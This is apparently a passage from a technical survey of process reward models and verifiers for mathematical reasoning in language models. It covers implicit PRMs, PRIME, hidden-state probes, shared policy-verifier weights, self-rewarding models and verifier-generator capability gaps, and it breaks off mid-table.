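In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. They used the same model as the implicit PRM's starting checkpoint and reference. The best version used DPO, a loss that compares a correct solution with an incorrect one. It averaged 50.4% in best-of-N tests, against 47.8% for a PRM they trained on the same solutions with Math-Shepherd's method. The version trained with cross-entropy averaged 48.4% and did not beat majority vote on its own.

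The team then removed the reference model from training, scoring or both. Without a reference, a step's reward depends only on its probability under the trained model. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy (%) on MATH-500 for the DPO version.

| Training | Scoring | Mistral-7B solutions | Llama-8B solutions | Llama-70B solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one solution | – | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
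| Untrained copy | No reference | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| With reference | With reference | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| With reference | No reference | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No reference | With reference | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No reference | No reference | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

The reference hardly mattered overall. Averaged over 4, 16 and 64 candidates, accuracy was 50.4% with the reference throughout and 50.3% without it. Removing it completely lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on the Mistral solutions and raised it by one or two points on the Llama solutions. These differences are between 6 and 16 problems out of 500, so chance could explain some of them.

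Yuan and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already gives good steps a high probability, so using it as the reference model and dividing by its probabilities cancels some of the useful signal. The untrained copy's results support this, since it raised accuracy from 44.6% to 52.2% when judging solutions from the same model. However, this checkpoint had already been through preference training, and one with less training might need the reference model more.

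The table also includes results on solutions from the PRM's own starting checkpoint (Llama-8B), a larger relative (Llama-70B) and an unrelated model (Mistral). With the reference throughout, the PRM closed 22%, 24% and 21% of the gap between one-solution accuracy and a perfect score, respectively, so it showed no advantage on its own checkpoint's solutions. This is weak evidence, because the share of problems with at least one correct candidate probably differs between the generators.

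When the policy is also training, the reference can be either the initial checkpoint or the policy's latest version. Cui, Yuan and colleagues tried both and got similar results in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). Using the latest version avoids running an extra model, since the policy has already computed the probabilities. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the policy's previous version as the reference.

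### PRIME: a fresh copy against a trained one

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, starts the policy, the PRM and the reference model from the same checkpoint. In their main runs, that checkpoint was Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 230,000 example answers. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The policy and the PRM both learn from these checks, and the policy also learns from the PRM's token rewards.

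Cui and colleagues compared a PRM that started as a fresh copy of the policy with EurusPRM, which they had trained beforehand. EurusPRM started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint but was then trained on about 500,000 extra solutions by Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The fresh copy led to a much better policy even though it had no earlier training as a verifier. They show this comparison only as curves and don't state the size of the gap. They do report average results across seven mathematics and programming benchmarks for adding the fresh copy to training that otherwise used only answer checks.

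| Training | Updates | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 0 | 66.2 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| Answer checks only | 240 | 73.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Answer checks and PRM | 240 | 78.2 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Answer checks and PRM | 592 | 79.2 | 42.1 | 43.9 |

The PRM added 4.1 points after the same number of updates. A fresh copy of the policy can therefore become a useful verifier during training, but these figures don't show that another starting point would have been worse.

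Cui and colleagues suspect that the fresh copy did better because it was trained only on the policy's own solutions, whereas EurusPRM had adapted to other models' writing. That would be an effect of training data rather than starting weights, since both PRMs descend from the policy's checkpoint. But by the team's counts, about 44% of EurusPRM's extra solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model the policy was built from.

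The zero rewards at the start may also have helped. In the first rounds the policy learns almost entirely from answer checks, and the PRM's influence grows as it learns to score the policy's outputs. EurusPRM gives non-zero rewards from the first round, so any errors in them affect the policy from the start. Updating EurusPRM during training worked better than leaving it fixed, but not as well as starting from a fresh copy of the policy.

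None of this rules out starting the verifier from an unrelated checkpoint. Any model with the policy's tokenizer could serve as an implicit PRM, and it would also start with zero rewards if its starting weights were used as the reference. It could then learn from the same solutions as the copy. PRIME's experiments don't compare a copy of the policy with an unrelated checkpoint.

### Do related models miss the same errors?

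In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge solutions from themselves, from other models in their family, and from other families. The study covered 37 models of up to 72B parameters and nine benchmarks. All the verifiers were generative, meaning they were ordinary language models prompted to judge solutions, with no verifier training.

Lu and colleagues measured how much a policy would gain if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are correct, so

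gain = correct share of accepted answers − policy's accuracy.

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 82%, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

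Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from verifying their own solutions, slightly more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in another family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but not from models in other families. A verifier also accepted more of a policy's wrong answers when the policy's solutions were more similar to its own.

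Shared errors would produce this pattern, but some of it may have other causes. A strong policy has less room to improve. If the verifier again accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a policy that is already right 90% of the time gains only 6 points. A strong verifier's own solutions are also more accurate than most of those it judges from other model families, so it gains less from judging itself. The rate of accepting wrong answers doesn't depend directly on how often the policy is right, but a strong model's wrong answers are probably harder for any verifier to spot.

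Many reasoning models also check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may find little because the model has already caught the errors it can. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did gain something from judging their own solutions.

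The study also can't isolate the effect of shared weights, because some pairs it counts as coming from different families have the same pretraining. It treats the pretrained and later versions of a model as separate families, and its DeepSeek models presumably include the distilled versions of R1, which DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama weights.

The strongest argument for starting a PRM as a copy of the policy is that it can learn things the policy didn't know, because its training labels include the right answers, whereas a prompted verifier has only the policy's knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' PRMs, better labels helped the same checkpoint find many more errors. But labels can only correct the kinds of error that appear in the training set, so the copy may still accept the policy's mistakes on new kinds of problem.

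### Lineage matters more when the scores train the policy

Using a verifier unrelated to the policy can also make reinforcement learning less effective. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied reward models trained on preferences. A reward model's benchmark score was a good guide to how well it would choose among finished responses, but a poorer guide to how well it would train a policy. The policy's performance could drop significantly if the reward model came from a different line of models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise matching the lineage instead of just taking the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

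This doesn't contradict the findings of Lu and colleagues, who tested selection, not training. In selection, a verifier whose errors differ from the policy's can reject answers that models related to the policy would accept. In training, the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, so an unrelated reward model judges text that differs more and more from its training data. Cui and colleagues suspected this problem with EurusPRM.

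The result may apply less strongly to PRMs for mathematics. Preference models score tone, format and helpfulness as well as accuracy, and model families differ a good deal in style, but whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the family. Matching the family may not be enough, because Malik and colleagues found that different checkpoints from the same model line produced reward models with different strengths.

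### Whose chance of success should the labels measure?

When labels come from sampled continuations, the developer also has to choose which model generates those continuations. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this model the prover. They reward a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer, and add this to an estimate of the policy's own chance of success.

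Labels can be uninformative when the policy is its own prover, for two reasons. A weak policy fails from almost any point in a solution, so its chance of success is near zero both before and after a step. And in reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct answer already pushes the policy towards steps that raise its own chance of success, so rewarding those steps again repeats the signal.

A very strong prover has the opposite problem. It can correct the mistake in step 4 and still reach 14, so its chance of success is close to 1 before and after the step. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies directly on strong provers' chances of success, the policies learned only to rephrase the question, since a strong prover can also succeed from a rephrased question.

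A prover of intermediate strength separates the steps better. One way to make such a prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 0.30 before step 4 and 0.05 after it, this probability falls from 1 − 0.70^K to 1 − 0.95^K.

| Attempts | Chance before step 4 | Chance after step 4 | Change |
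|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.19 | −0.57 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

Four attempts give the clearest signal in this invented case, and Setlur and colleagues found the same in practice. They used Gemma 2 models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. In guided search with the 2B policy, the four-attempt prover beat both the two-attempt and 32-attempt provers. With the 9B policy, including a four-attempt prover's rewards made search about eight times as compute-efficient as using only the policy's own chance of success.

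A larger prover wasn't always better. In guided search, the 9B model was the best prover for the 2B policy, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B policy. But the 27B policy did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself. According to the paper's theory, a good prover's success rate changes clearly depending on which step the policy takes, and it doesn't rank those steps very differently from the policy's own success rate. A model weaker than the policy can meet both conditions.

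The objection to using the policy as its own prover is weaker in practice than in theory. It concerns the average update, and a verifier's estimate could still reduce the noise from having only a few solutions per problem. The objection also doesn't rule out using an earlier version of the policy. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the best prover for both the 2B and 9B policies was the fine-tuned 2B model, which was an earlier checkpoint of the 2B policy. PRIME's frozen reference model has a similar role, because the implicit PRM's running total is an average over that model's continuations.

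The choice of prover affects only the labels, so a developer worried about shared errors could still start the verifier from the policy's checkpoint and take the labels from another model's continuations.

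## Can the policy and the verifier share weights?

The policy and the verifier can share weights, and sharing makes verification take much less compute. A probe with under 10 million parameters of its own can find wrong steps about as well as a 7B PRM, because it uses hidden states that the policy has already computed. Developers can also train one model to both solve problems and judge solutions. In the most direct comparison, such a model judged whole solutions about as accurately as a separate verifier, but training for one job can make it worse at the other.

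### From a probe to a single model

| Design | What the verifier shares | Weights that verifier training changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a frozen policy | The policy's hidden states | The probe's only | The hidden states contain no sign of the error |
| Adapter on a shared backbone | The policy's weights | Small added matrices | The model has to read every solution again |
| Jointly trained scoring head | Every layer except the last | The head and the backbone | Learning to judge harms solving |
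| One model prompted for both jobs | Everything | All of them | The model rewards its own mistakes |

In training, a gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. A probe's gradient stops at the probe's input, so training the probe doesn't affect the solutions the policy writes. If the policy and verifier instead share a backbone through a joint head, the gradient continues into that backbone, and the resulting weight changes may make the policy worse.

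Let g_s be the gradient of the solving loss on the shared weights, g_v the gradient of the verification loss, and λ the importance the developer gives to verification. A small update of size η changes the solving loss by about

−η(|g_s|² + λ g_s · g_v).

If the solving gradient g_s and the judging gradient g_v point in similar directions, g_s · g_v is positive and learning to judge also helps the model solve problems. If the gradients conflict, g_s · g_v is negative. For example, if |g_s|² is 1 and g_s · g_v is −0.5, giving the judging loss a weight of λ = 1 makes solving improve half as fast as it would alone. With λ = 2 solving stops improving, and with λ = 4 it gets worse.

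An adapter such as LoRA avoids this conflict. It keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains two small matrices, A and B. A layer with input h then computes Wh when the model solves a problem and Wh + BAh when it judges a solution. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together hold 0.8% as many numbers as W. But the adapter changes the hidden states, so the model has to recompute them to judge a solution it has just written. Sharing weights this way therefore saves memory but little computation. The main experiments on sharing use probes, heads or prompts, so it is unclear how adapters compare.

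### ReProbe

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, trained a step-level probe for several policies, chiefly Qwen3-8B. It works as follows.

1. As the frozen policy writes, the probe collects signals for each token. One version uses hidden states from all layers. The other uses the policy's scores for the likeliest next tokens and its attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each of the five preceding tokens.
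2. A linear layer compresses the signals to 512 numbers per token.
3. A single transformer layer combines information across the tokens of the step, and averaging them gives one vector.
4. A small two-layer network turns the vector into a probability that the step is correct.

For training, Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, about 32,000 in all. DeepSeek-R1 labelled every step in one version, and Qwen3-8B itself did so in the other. Ni and colleagues call the second version self-supervised, but the labeller was also given the correct answer, which Qwen3-8B didn't have when it wrote the solutions. Training the hidden-state probe took about four GPU-hours.

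The test covered three datasets in mathematics, three in planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and two of general questions. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. A perfect verifier scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong.

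| Verifier | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Skywork 1.5B PRM | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe on hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Probe on hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Probe on attention and token scores, own labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |

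In mathematics, the best probe scored slightly below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the 7B PRM of Zhang and colleagues (0.498 against 0.514). It scored clearly higher elsewhere, although its training problems were all mathematical. Five of the eight datasets are outside mathematics, so the overall average favours the probe. The mathematics scores are more relevant for a developer who only needs to judge mathematics.

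The probes did worse with some other policies. The table compares each probe with the PRM that had the best overall score for the same policy.

| Policy | Mathematics, probe | Mathematics, PRM | Elsewhere, probe | Elsewhere, PRM | Overall, probe | Overall, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.403 | 0.371 | 0.474 | 0.460 | 0.447 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.667 | 0.595 | 0.604 | 0.565 |
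| Phi-4 | 0.300 | 0.373 | 0.538 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.748 | 0.558 | 0.532 | 0.585 | 0.613 |

Outside mathematics, the probe scored higher than the PRM for all four policies, though only barely for Phi-4. In mathematics, it scored lower for three of them. The gap for Qwen3-32B comes entirely from GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.535 and the PRM scored 0.930.

Finding wrong steps didn't always help in choosing better answers. In best-of-N tests with Qwen3-8B, the self-labelled hidden-state probe averaged 62.3% and the 7B PRM 61.5%, against 59.8% for a single solution. With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe reached 60.6%, the same as choosing the solution the policy gave the highest probability, while the best 7B PRM reached 63.0%.

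The probe looks better in guided search with Qwen3-8B. The version with DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged 76.6%, against 70.7% for the same 7B PRM. But on MATH, search reached at most 90.3% with any verifier, below the 92.4% that single solutions scored in the best-of-N tests. Unless the two tests used different problems, the search made Qwen3-8B worse at MATH.

### Is the probe 810 times smaller?

Ni and colleagues report that their probes compete with PRMs up to 810 times larger. That ratio counts only the probe's own weights, since 8 billion divided by 810 is just under 10 million. But the probe needs the hidden states of an 8B model, which does most of the processing of the solution. Counting that model, the whole verifier is about as large as the PRMs.

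The ratio is a fair measure of added memory only when the policy is running anyway. If the solution comes from another model, Qwen3-8B has to process the text first, which takes about the same resources as running an 8B PRM.

The 10 million figure is also hard to reconcile with the probe's design. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so compressing all of them together to 512 numbers would take about 75 million weights. The probe presumably uses fewer layers or combines them before compressing.

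The measured time saving was much smaller than 810-fold. Scoring 500 MATH solutions one at a time, not counting the time to generate them, took 14 seconds with the self-labelled probe, 17 seconds with Skywork's 1.5B PRM and 34 seconds with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

A better backbone could explain some of the probe's advantage outside mathematics, since Qwen3-8B is a newer, general model and the PRM has an older mathematical backbone. The backbone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the probe on Qwen3-1.7B also beat the 7B PRMs, on steps that the 1.7B model had written. Access to the policy's own hidden states seems to have helped too.

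The test labels are also uncertain, because they came from DeepSeek-R1, which judged each step with access to the reference answer. It agreed with human labels on 95% of 17,067 steps from PRM800K, and on 87% to 99% of the steps that Ni and colleagues checked by hand from the other datasets. A 5% error rate is substantial when only 14.5% of Qwen3-8B's MATH steps are wrong, so the gap of 0.016 in mathematics is too small to mean much. A probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels might also score well by learning its labelling biases, but this can't be the main reason for the good results, because the self-labelled probe did better on average.

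A probe also works for only one policy, because other models encode information differently in their hidden states. Further training can also change the hidden states of the original policy. In either case, the developer has to train a new probe, whereas an ordinary PRM can score text from any model.

### Using the probe to save PRM calls

A developer can run the probe on every step and use a PRM only where the probe's estimated chance of an error exceeds a threshold, as in Ni and colleagues' cascade.

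With a threshold of 0.3, the cascade skipped about 56% of PRM evaluations on MATH and matched the PRM's score of 0.585. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs, the same threshold reduced the score from 0.301 to 0.234. A threshold of 0.1 kept the score at 0.303 but skipped only 31% of the evaluations. The developer therefore has to tune the threshold for each kind of problem.

Skipping 56% of the evaluations saves less than 56% of the computation, because the PRM must still process everything before each step it evaluates. If the probe flags only step 4 of the fraction problem, the PRM must still process steps 1 to 4 and skips only the short fifth step. The saving is largest when the probe flags no steps in a solution, because the PRM can then skip the whole solution.

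### How much do hidden states add?

Part of a probe's accuracy may come from features visible in the text, such as its length, so a fair test needs a baseline that doesn't use hidden states.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained an ORM with about 2 million parameters that reads the hidden state at the end of each step. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, it chose the right answer from eight candidates for 86.3% of problems. A verifier of similar size that used only the text scored 82.2% and was close to random at ranking solutions to the same problem. But the text-only verifier had no pretraining, while the hidden states came from a pretrained model. The comparison therefore shows that a tiny verifier needs a pretrained model's representations, but it doesn't show that they have to come from the policy.

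The same method matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four Qwen3 sizes. It nearly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K but fell behind it on harder benchmarks, especially AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

With models that reason at length, Li and Zhu ranked MATH-500 solutions more accurately when they used hidden states only from the final answer rather than from the reasoning as well. For Qwen3-4B, the chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 0.67 to 0.88. They suggest that hidden states from the reasoning can reflect a mistaken idea that the model later abandons. This is a bigger problem for a PRM, which has to score the intermediate steps.

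*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on long reasoning by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A probe trained on final answers ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one with probability 0.81. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B. Using hidden states therefore improved on text features by only three or four percentage points.

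The probes were worse at finding where a solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step after which sampled continuations almost never reached the right answer. They compared the probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, since these steps tend to come late. At 4B, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. At 8B, the only probe they tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

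These results don't contradict those for ReProbe, because a policy can still recover after a wrong step. The labels were also noisy, coming from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, and the average of five probes did beat the rule in one setting. But Ni and colleagues compared their probes with PRMs and measures of the policy's uncertainty, not with a classifier based on length or position, so it is unclear how much of ReProbe's accuracy these simple cues could explain.

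### Adding a scoring head to the policy

Early work kept the policy, or generator, separate from the verifier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) stopped training their generator after two passes through the data because further training made its solutions less varied. Using a separate verifier let them train it without affecting the generator.

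The verifier did train on both objectives, however, learning to predict whether a solution was correct while continuing to learn to predict its text. The auxiliary language-modelling loss improved the verifier, apparently because it helped the model understand the solutions. But the experiment couldn't show whether learning to judge solutions would have harmed the generator.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, put both jobs in one model. They added a scoring head with a few thousand weights to DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, next to the layer that predicts tokens. The head gives each partial solution a value between −1 (certain to fail) and 1 (certain to succeed). The shared model minimises

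−log π(correct solution) + β Σ (V − target)²,

where π is the probability the policy gives the solution, V is the head's value after each step, and β sets the importance of judging. The policy learns only from correct solutions, while the head learns from correct and incorrect ones.

The targets come from a tree search that explores many continuations of each step and averages their results. If two of eight continuations from the faulty step 4 reach 14, the target is about (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. After each of three rounds of training, the updated model builds new trees, so the head learns from the current policy's solutions.

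The model can then use its own head to guide a search, in which the policy generates five continuations of each partial solution it has kept. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH and the average time per problem.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| Majority vote over five | 61.8 | 2.9 |
| Guided search, keeping one partial solution | 62.8 | 3.1 |
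| Guided search, keeping three | 66.3 | 2.3 |

The head added 4.5 points to majority vote in less time. The same team used this design again in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). But *AlphaMath*'s main results don't include a separate value model trained on the same trees, so it's unclear from them whether sharing weights lowered accuracy.

### Using the same output layer for both jobs

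*Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison. In its method, RL^V, the policy writes solutions during reinforcement learning and a program checks the answers. The same model then learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score, so the model has no scoring head. Sareen and colleagues call this a generative verifier, but it writes no reasoning before the verdict. It scores whole solutions, so the results may not carry over to PRMs.

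They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in this way and compared it with three alternatives: a scoring head on the policy, a policy prompted to judge solutions without being trained to, and a separate verifier trained on solutions from the same run. The shared model was clearly better than the scoring head or the prompted policy, both at solving problems and at judging solutions. Its judgements were about as accurate as the separate verifier's. Sharing weights therefore seems to have reduced accuracy very little in this case, although the comparison covers only one small model and one training dataset.

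The poor results for a separate scoring head seem to conflict with *AlphaMath*. A new head starts with random weights, so its early gradients may disturb the backbone, whereas a yes-or-no question uses an output layer that already works. *AlphaMath* trained on correct solutions and tree-search values instead of with reinforcement learning, which may have made its head easier to train.

How much verification interfered with solving depended on the reinforcement learning method. With GRPO, which rescales each solution's reward by the average and spread for its problem, giving verification more importance raised judging accuracy from about 50% (chance level) to 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which compares each reward with the average of the others, judging improved by a similar amount, and solving accuracy peaked when the two objectives had equal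 importance (λ = 1) and declined only slightly beyond that.

A jointly trained verifier could also become too specialised in its own policy's latest solutions. Sareen and colleagues tested this by using the trained model to judge solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The original model solved 34.1% of problems in one attempt, compared with 58.6% for the trained model. Weighting each solution's vote by the verifier's score still beat an ordinary majority vote by five points, so the verifier was useful well outside its latest training data.

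### Models that reward themselves

A model can also provide the rewards for its own training. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math to reward their own individual steps. These models are generative verifiers.

The models were first trained on about 29,000 worked solutions and 4,000 example judgements. In each later round, a model generated six candidates for the next step, compared them in pairs, and picked the best and the worst. Training then made the best step more likely and the worst less likely. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks and on 500 step comparisons.

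| Stage | Solving, 7B | Judging, 7B | Solving, 72B | Judging, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.1 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| After the examples | 51.3 | 92.8 | 55.9 | 95.6 |
| First round | 53.8 | 91.6 | 59.4 | 95.8 |
| Second round | 54.2 | 92.0 | 59.3 | 95.2 |
| Third round | 55.7 | 92.2 | 60.6 | 95.6 |

Three rounds of training as a solver hardly changed either model's accuracy as a judge. The largest drop, 1.2 points for the 7B model, amounts to six of 500 comparisons. But most of the improvement came from the examples, before either model rewarded itself.

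The gain from self-rewarding is also less certain than it appears from the averages. The 7B model improved by 4.4 points over the three rounds, but more than half of this came from two small tests, where it solved two more problems out of 30 and four more out of 40. On the four larger benchmarks, the average gain was about 2.6 points.

The shared model's judging skill also came from other models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a separate 72B PRM on PRM800K to select pairs of steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the example judgements. They kept only pairs on which the PRM and o1 agreed, and built the 500 test comparisons the same way. A score of 92% therefore measures agreement with those two models on relatively clear cases.

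After the examples, nothing outside the model checked its judgements, so any preference it had as a judge could affect how it solved problems. Over the three rounds, the 72B model's average step on MATH grew from 61 to 97 tokens, while the number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think this partly reflects the model's preferences as a judge. The longer steps may be better, but a judge that favoured length regardless of quality would produce the same pattern.

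### What sharing saves and costs

The table estimates the extra resources needed to judge eight 500-token solutions from a 7B policy. It assumes that each weight takes two bytes, that the policy keeps what it computed while writing the solutions, and that the yes-or-no question is 20 tokens long.

| Verifier | Extra weights in memory (GB) | Extra operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 7B PRM | 14 | 56 |
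| Adapter of rank 16 | About 0.1 | 56 |
| Probe with 10 million parameters | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Joint scoring head | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Yes-or-no question to the policy | 0 | 2 |
| Policy writes 1,000 tokens about each solution | 0 | 112 |

Sharing saves more memory in training, because common optimisers need about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for a separate 7B verifier. The hidden states from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B take up about 147 MB for a 500-token solution, so a probe has to process them during generation, store them, or use fewer layers. A developer who can reach the policy only through an online service usually can't get the hidden states.

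The main drawback of sharing weights is that the verifier is less independent of the policy. Training can change how a separate copy of the policy represents a solution, whereas a probe has to use the frozen policy's hidden states as they are. If those hidden states at step 4 contain no sign that 2 × 7 is 14, the probe has too few parameters to compute it.

Ni and colleagues give some idea of how much a second verifier helps. They trained a simple formula to combine a probe's score with that of a 7B PRM trained on human labels. On MATH, the probe alone scored 0.529, the PRM alone 0.586 and the combination 0.613. On GSM8K, the probe scored 0.594, the PRM 0.613 and the combination 0.674. The combination beat both verifiers on both datasets, so each must have caught some errors that the other missed.

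A shared verifier also changes whenever the policy does. Even if a developer stops training the scoring head, further training of the backbone can change the score of the same solution. A threshold set before an update may then be too strict or too lenient, and average scores could rise because the solutions improved or because the verifier now gives higher scores to solutions of the same quality. Scoring a fixed set of labelled solutions after each update would reveal such a shift. Using an old checkpoint as the verifier would prevent it, but the developer would again need memory for a second model.

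## Must a verifier be as capable as the generator it judges?

A verifier doesn't have to match its generator in size or problem-solving skill. A 1.5B verifier has helped select better solutions from a 32B generator, and a 7B PRM has done the same for a 72B generator on most benchmarks. But stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect, so even a large verifier may add little. Among models prompted to judge, better solvers tend to be better judges.

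### Size and skill

The idea that a verifier must match its generator combines two claims. One is that the verifier needs at least as many parameters, and the other is that it must solve the problems at least as often when it tries them itself. A verifier can meet one requirement but not the other, because a newer small model may be a better solver than an older large one.

Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. In the fraction problem, a verifier can test an answer by substitution, without setting up an equation. For the answer 14, the denominator is 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 is 2/5, as required. The answer 7 gives 7/14, which is 1/2, so it is wrong.

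Many problems have no such shortcut. If a solution to a counting problem leaves out a case, every written step may be valid, and the verifier has to find the missing case itself. The claim that a verifier must be as capable as the generator is more plausible for such errors.

### When filtering helps

Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and a verifier accepts or rejects each solution. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

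p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)],

where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR is the true negative rate. The top line counts solutions that are correct and accepted, and the bottom line counts everything accepted. Subtracting p gives the improvement from filtering:

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR + TNR − 1) / A,

where A is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. Filtering therefore helps only if TPR + TNR is greater than 1. A verifier that accepts everything has rates of 1 and 0, and one that flips a coin has rates of 0.5 and 0.5. Both add up to exactly 1, and neither changes the generator's accuracy.

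In the formula, the sizes of the verifier and the generator matter only through their effect on p and the two rates.

A verifier's true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect solutions it rejects, can greatly affect how many of the solutions it accepts are correct. For example, if half of a generator's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, a TNR of 0.68 means it accepts 45 correct and 16 incorrect solutions out of every 100, so 74% of the accepted solutions are correct. With a TNR of 0.17, it accepts 45 correct and about 42 incorrect solutions, so only 52% are correct.

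The 50% and 90% are invented, but both TNRs were measured on the same verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B judge solutions to mathematics problems. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters as the verifier. A verifier can therefore be larger than the generator and still not be useful.

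### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models with 2B to 72B parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier. The verifiers were generative and had no special training as judges, so the results apply only loosely to discriminative PRMs.

There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing general knowledge, and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The verifiers judged eight of each 64, four correct and four incorrect where possible, without seeing the answer.

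A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, which could make its errors look harder to detect than they are. To avoid this, the team calculated each TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Nearly every verifier still rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions as the generators became stronger. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that the team added, showed the same trend. Recognising correct solutions was easier. Most TPRs were above 0.7, and they rose slightly with stronger generators.

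Weak generators often contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, and a verifier can notice these without fully understanding the problem. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in wrong solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

Some of Qwen2.5-72B's leniency towards Qwen3-32B could come from their being in the same model family, since related models tend to accept one another's wrong answers. That can't explain the whole trend, which also appeared with verifiers from other families.

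These results favour pairing a strong verifier with a modest generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. The 9B model made more mistakes, but GPT-4o could catch more of them. Across all problems in each area, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

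### When does skill at solving matter?

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better judges. In mathematics, the relationship was nearly linear, which seems to support the skill claim. The relationship looks different when problems are grouped by difficulty, measured as the average success rate of all 15 models.

| Difficulty | Average success rate | Relationship between solving and judging |
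|---|---|---|
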